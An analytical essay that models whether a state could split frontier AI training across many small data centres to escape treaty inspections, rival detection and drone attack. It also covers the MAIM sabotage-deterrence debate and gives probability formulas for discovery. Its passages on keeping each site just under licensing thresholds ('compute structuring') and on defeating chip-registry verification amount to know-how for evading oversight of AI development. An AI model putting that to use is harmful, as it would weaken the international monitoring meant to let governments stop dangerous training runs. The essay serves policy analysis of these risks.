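A state could stay outside an AI treaty, as India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without ever joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, explains why the leading AI state might refuse to take part in monitoring. If a large lead brought a lasting and decisive advantage, monitoring would warn other states in time to weaken it.

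Refusing to join a treaty could hurt a country that buys its chips abroad. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, three include export controls on AI chips, and MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict outsiders' access to cloud computing. Outsiders might even be attacked. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* cites a 2023 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI and wrote that signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement violated it. A state outside the treaty would not have to hide from inspectors, but it might have to protect its hardware.

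### How well hidden must each small site be?

Suppose that a rival would find a single site with probability p. If the state uses n sites instead, and the rival finds each one independently with probability q, the chance that it finds at least one is 1 − (1 − q)^n. This is lower than p only if

q < 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

The table gives this limit for two invented values of p, one for a site a rival would probably find and one for a site the rival would probably miss.

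| Number of sites | Limit on q if p = 90% | Limit on q if p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 300 | 0.8% | 0.07% |

If a programme uses ten times as many sites, each has to be about ten times as hard to find for the programme to stay as well hidden. Splitting a 100-megawatt programme into 20 sites of 5 megawatts might make each site hard enough to find, because sites stop being conspicuous from above at around that size. Going on to 300 sites of one megawatt would help less, since a site that already looks ordinary can't become much less noticeable.

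A ministry that can already hide one site well, so that a rival has only a 20% chance of finding it, has little to gain from dispersal. Ten sites would be safer only if the rival had less than a 2.2% chance of finding each.

Some discoveries don't depend on finding buildings at all. An official with the list of addresses might defect, or a hacker might get into the machine that coordinates the training. If s is the chance of a central leak that exposes everything,

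chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − s) × (1 − q)^n

Even if every site were invisible (q = 0), the risk would still equal s, the chance of a central leak. If that chance were 20%, no number of sites could bring the risk below 20%.

A single site can leak too. If its leak risk were the same as a dispersed programme's, s would cancel out and the limits in the table would stand. But a dispersed programme probably has more people who know about it. Suppose the leak risk is 20% for one site and 40% for ten. If p is 90%, the limit on q falls only from 21% to 18%. If p is 20%, the total risk for the single site is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%, so ten sites would be worse even if nobody could see them, because their leak risk alone is 40%.

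The formula also counts finding one site as discovering the programme, though one small site may prove little about the rest. In the earlier example of 20 sites with a 10% chance of finding each, a rival had an 88% chance of finding at least one, but would have only about a seven-in-a-million chance of finding at least half through separate searches. The second figure is far too low, because finding one site can lead to the next. Still, an audience that needs to know about most of the programme will usually depend on a leak, unlike one that can act on evidence of a single site.

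### Four situations

The next table compares one site with many in four situations. Every input is invented, so the rows can be compared with each other but are not forecasts. In the first four rows, searchers have a 90% chance of finding a single site, and there is a 20% chance of a central leak however many sites the state uses. The last column is the added gain, (p₀ − p₁) × C, where C is the state's loss if it is found out, set at 100 units.

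| Situation | What counts as discovery | One site | Many sites | Added gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty, a watching rival | Rival learns that the programme exists | 92% | 90% (20 sites) | 2 |
| No treaty, a watching rival | Rival locates at least half the chips | 92% | 20% (20 sites) | 72 |
| Treaty that registers clusters by size | Inspectors prove a breach | 92% | 44% (700 sites) | 48 |
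| Treaty with a chip registry and challenge inspections | Inspectors prove a breach | 94% | 93% (20 sites) or 99% (700 sites) | 1 or −5 |
| Programme hidden from its own oversight committees | Committee learns that it exists | 55% | 53% to 64% (10 sites) | 2 to −9 |

When no treaty applies and a rival is watching, dispersal makes sense for a state that mainly fears sabotage. Twenty mid-sized sites on private fibre would need few extra chips, so the cost might be tolerable. A state that mainly fears sanctions or a faster rival programme would do better to rent part of a large, publicly known commercial data centre.

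A treaty that registers clusters by size is the most favourable case for hiding a programme by dispersal. Kryś and colleagues warn of "compute structuring", or splitting up hardware to stay below a reporting limit. A site below the size limit breaks no rule by itself, so inspectors who find one still have to show that it works with others.

Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in existing proposals. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would require a licence for clusters above 10^18 operations a second, which is about 500 H100s. A state that wanted to match Grok 4's training run with sites of that size would need about 700 of them, if Epoch AI's estimates of the losses from slow links hold that far out. Suppose that inspectors had a 0.5% chance of finding each. They would have a 97% chance of finding at least one. But if they could tie a site to the network only one time in ten,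 their chance of proving a breach by searching would be

1 − (1 − 0.005 × 0.1)^700 ≈ 30%

or 44% with the central leak. Almost all the protection comes from the difficulty of proving what a site is for, and very little from the difficulty of finding it.

A lower size limit makes dispersal harder. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, sets its licensing threshold at 10^17 operations a second, or about 50 H100s. The same run would then need more than 10,000 sites, none of which could hold a model of more than about 330 billion parameters. Rahman argues that rules on computing power have to be designed with such evasion in mind, and most drafters have proposed more than a size limit. Seven of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's review include a registry of chip locations. A treaty that relied on a size limit alone would probably be the result of a weak compromise.

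Under a treaty with both a chip registry and challenge inspections, a single room of unregistered chips is a breach. Six of the eight proposals include challenge inspections. The figures in the table are based on an assumed 30% chance that the registry reveals 100,000 missing chips, and a 60% chance that it reveals the 350,000 that 700 small sites would need. Twenty sites linked by private fibre need no extra chips and do about as well as one site.

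Dispersal might still soften the consequences of being caught. A state caught with 5,000 chips could admit to those and deny the rest, and the other parties would find it hard to prove it had more. That lowers C without changing p₁. Even so, a state that expected to break this kind of treaty would do better to use a military exclusion or not join.

**A programme hidden from its own oversight committees.** In the earlier example, a committee might learn of a secret programme from its buildings, its money or an insider. Instead of dispersing the training, the American executive can lawfully use a waived special access programme. Officials willing to break the law and tell nobody would find it easier to hide the training in the budget of a data centre the committee had already approved, much as British ministers hid Chevaline.

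### Protection from attack

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Middle East in response to an American military operation. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes structural damage, power loss, and water damage from the fire-suppression systems. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had hit the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* reports that another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai a month later, and that Iran then named eighteen large technology companies as legitimate targets.

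None of these sites was secret. Dispersal can protect against such attacks without hiding anything, so this gain doesn't belong in the formula for added gain. If a programme has n equal sites and an attacker destroys k of them,

share of capacity left = 1 − k/n

A decisive hit on a programme's only site leaves it with no capacity. If a programme with 20 sites loses five, it keeps 75% of its capacity, and a training run with 60 days left would take 80. Dispersal gives this protection even if the attacker knows where all 20 sites are, and even if the programme's own legislature, public and treaty partners know all about it.

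The training method determines how much of this protection a state gets. With Decoupled DiLoCo, a run can continue after losing a site, though researchers have tried the method with only a handful of sites. An attack on its central machine would interrupt the run, but each site would still have a recent copy of the model to restart from. Keeping those copies also makes the model easier to steal. Epoch AI's ring of power plants synchronises after every step, so losing a site would halt the run until engineers rerouted the traffic.

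Brookings notes that disabling a site's cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline, so an attacker doesn't have to reach the chips. Twenty sites that depend on the same part of the electricity grid could therefore fail together, and the March attacks show that one country's drones can reach several sites at once. Dispersal protects a programme only if it has many sites, far apart, with separate power supplies.

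The other way to protect a programme is to fortify one site. Brookings lists reinforced buildings, underground halls, anti-drone jamming and air defences, but judges that they are costly and might not hold against sustained swarms of cheap drones or attacks on the power supply. A state that mostly fears missiles should prefer many sites, but one that mostly fears spies should probably still fortify a single site, because guards and air defences cost less at one place than at twenty.

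The same resilience creates risks for everyone else. Kryś and colleagues list the loss of "shutdownability", the ability to stop a training run from outside, among the dangers of distributed training. A government that wanted to halt a dangerous run in another country, or a reckless one in its own, would face the same problem as the drone operator.

### A deterrence proposal that depends on finding the chips

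Some strategists want AI projects to stay easy to attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine, but MAIM threatens sabotage before a rival succeeds, where the nuclear doctrine threatens retaliation after an attack. The argument has four steps:

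1. A state with sole control of superintelligent AI could develop weapons that overwhelm every rival, perhaps including their nuclear forces.
2. No rival could trust it to hold back, so rivals would prefer to disable its project first.
3. Rivals are able to do this, because leading AI projects are exposed.
4. Each state expects the others to act, so none makes the attempt.

Sabotage would start with covert operations and cyberattacks, with missiles as a last resort. One proposed trigger for sabotage is a project that hands AI research over entirely to AI systems, so that each generation designs the next. The proposal also recommends building data centres in remote places, so that an attack on one would not kill civilians.

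Dispersal bears on the third step, which Hendrycks and Khoja support with three facts about leading projects: they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in huge, hot buildings, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Dispersal weakens only the first. It gives hackers more sites to attack and often increases the number of chips the state must buy. A rival that couldn't find the buildings could still steal the model, corrupt the training or block the chip supply, so dispersal would rule out missile strikes well before it ruled out sabotage.

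### Would dispersal unsettle deterrence?

Nuclear deterrence works partly because a launch is unmistakable. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that AI development will ever be as visible. They suggest that distributed computing or concealed data centres might keep a project relatively secret, and that a state could move its training elsewhere after an attack.

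Jason Ross Arnold extends this point in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), arguing that many laboratories, some with several sites, give intelligence services far more to watch than they can cover. Missing a real project lets a rival win, while mistaking an ordinary project for a dangerous one may start a needless conflict. If each side fears that the other is about to attack by mistake, each has a reason to attack first.

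Small sites would make the second mistake much more common. Suppose that 20 secret sites sit among 20,000 ordinary small data centres, and that analysts recognise 90% of the secret ones but wrongly flag 1% of the rest. They would flag 18 secret sites and 200 innocent ones, so about 11 in 12 of their targets would be wrong. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a single mistake of this kind, in which a state begins to hide its work and a rival therefore wrongly believes that a particular data centre is training the most advanced system yet. The rival fires missiles at it, risking nuclear war. The paper also predicts that progress in hardware, algorithms and distributed training will eventually make big data centres unnecessary, so this kind of deterrence could slow AI for a while but not stop it.

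Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They want the threat of sabotage to hold for some years, until states can agree on inspections. They also argue that if a state fortified its project and dismissed demands for transparency, other states would have "ample confirmation" that it meant harm. Their argument concerns hardening, but a rival might well interpret secret dispersal in the same way. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the proposal suggests that states might agree to keep their computing centralised so that it stays vulnerable, in which case dispersal would itself violate the agreement.

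Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, draws the opposite conclusion in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure would make the world more stable. Cold War deterrence worked because neither side could destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, and he thinks MAIM reverses that logic by keeping both sides permanently vulnerable to such a strike. He also doubts that the threat is credible, since neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, by his RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026), likewise favours a more resilient AI ecosystem over attempts to win the race or slow it.

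The disagreement is about what a rival fears. A hidden nuclear submarine reassures its owner without giving it a way to win, because it can only retaliate, whereas a training run that nobody can stop might produce the advantage that the rival fears. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, without any country suddenly gaining total dominance, in which case a well-protected programme isn't much of a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a country that automated AI research could leave its rivals far behind, in which case a project those rivals couldn't reach would alarm them most.

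Open dispersal would probably avoid most of the false alarms that secret dispersal would cause, but it would lose the protection of being hard to find. A state that published the addresses of its 20 sites would still have 75% of its capacity after losing five, and its rivals wouldn't have to guess which buildings mattered.

### Dispersal as evidence of bad faith

Honest developers also use many sites when electricity is scarce. Brookings reports that a grid connection can take years in parts of the United States, and that some counties have stopped approving new data centres.

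Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of large programmes are secretly breaking a treaty, and that 60% of the cheats and 30% of the honest ones use many sites. The chance that a programme with many sites is cheating is then

(0.02 × 0.6) ÷ (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.3) ≈ 4%

The discovery has doubled the suspicion, but from a very low start.

The sizes of the sites would be more revealing. A developer short of power makes each site as large as the local supply allows, and the smallest in Epoch AI's 23-site plan would draw about 300 megawatts. A cheating programme would keep every site slightly below the reporting limit, even where more power was available. If half of cheating programmes showed that pattern and only 1% of honest ones did, seeing it would raise the probability that a programme was cheating from 2% to about 50%.
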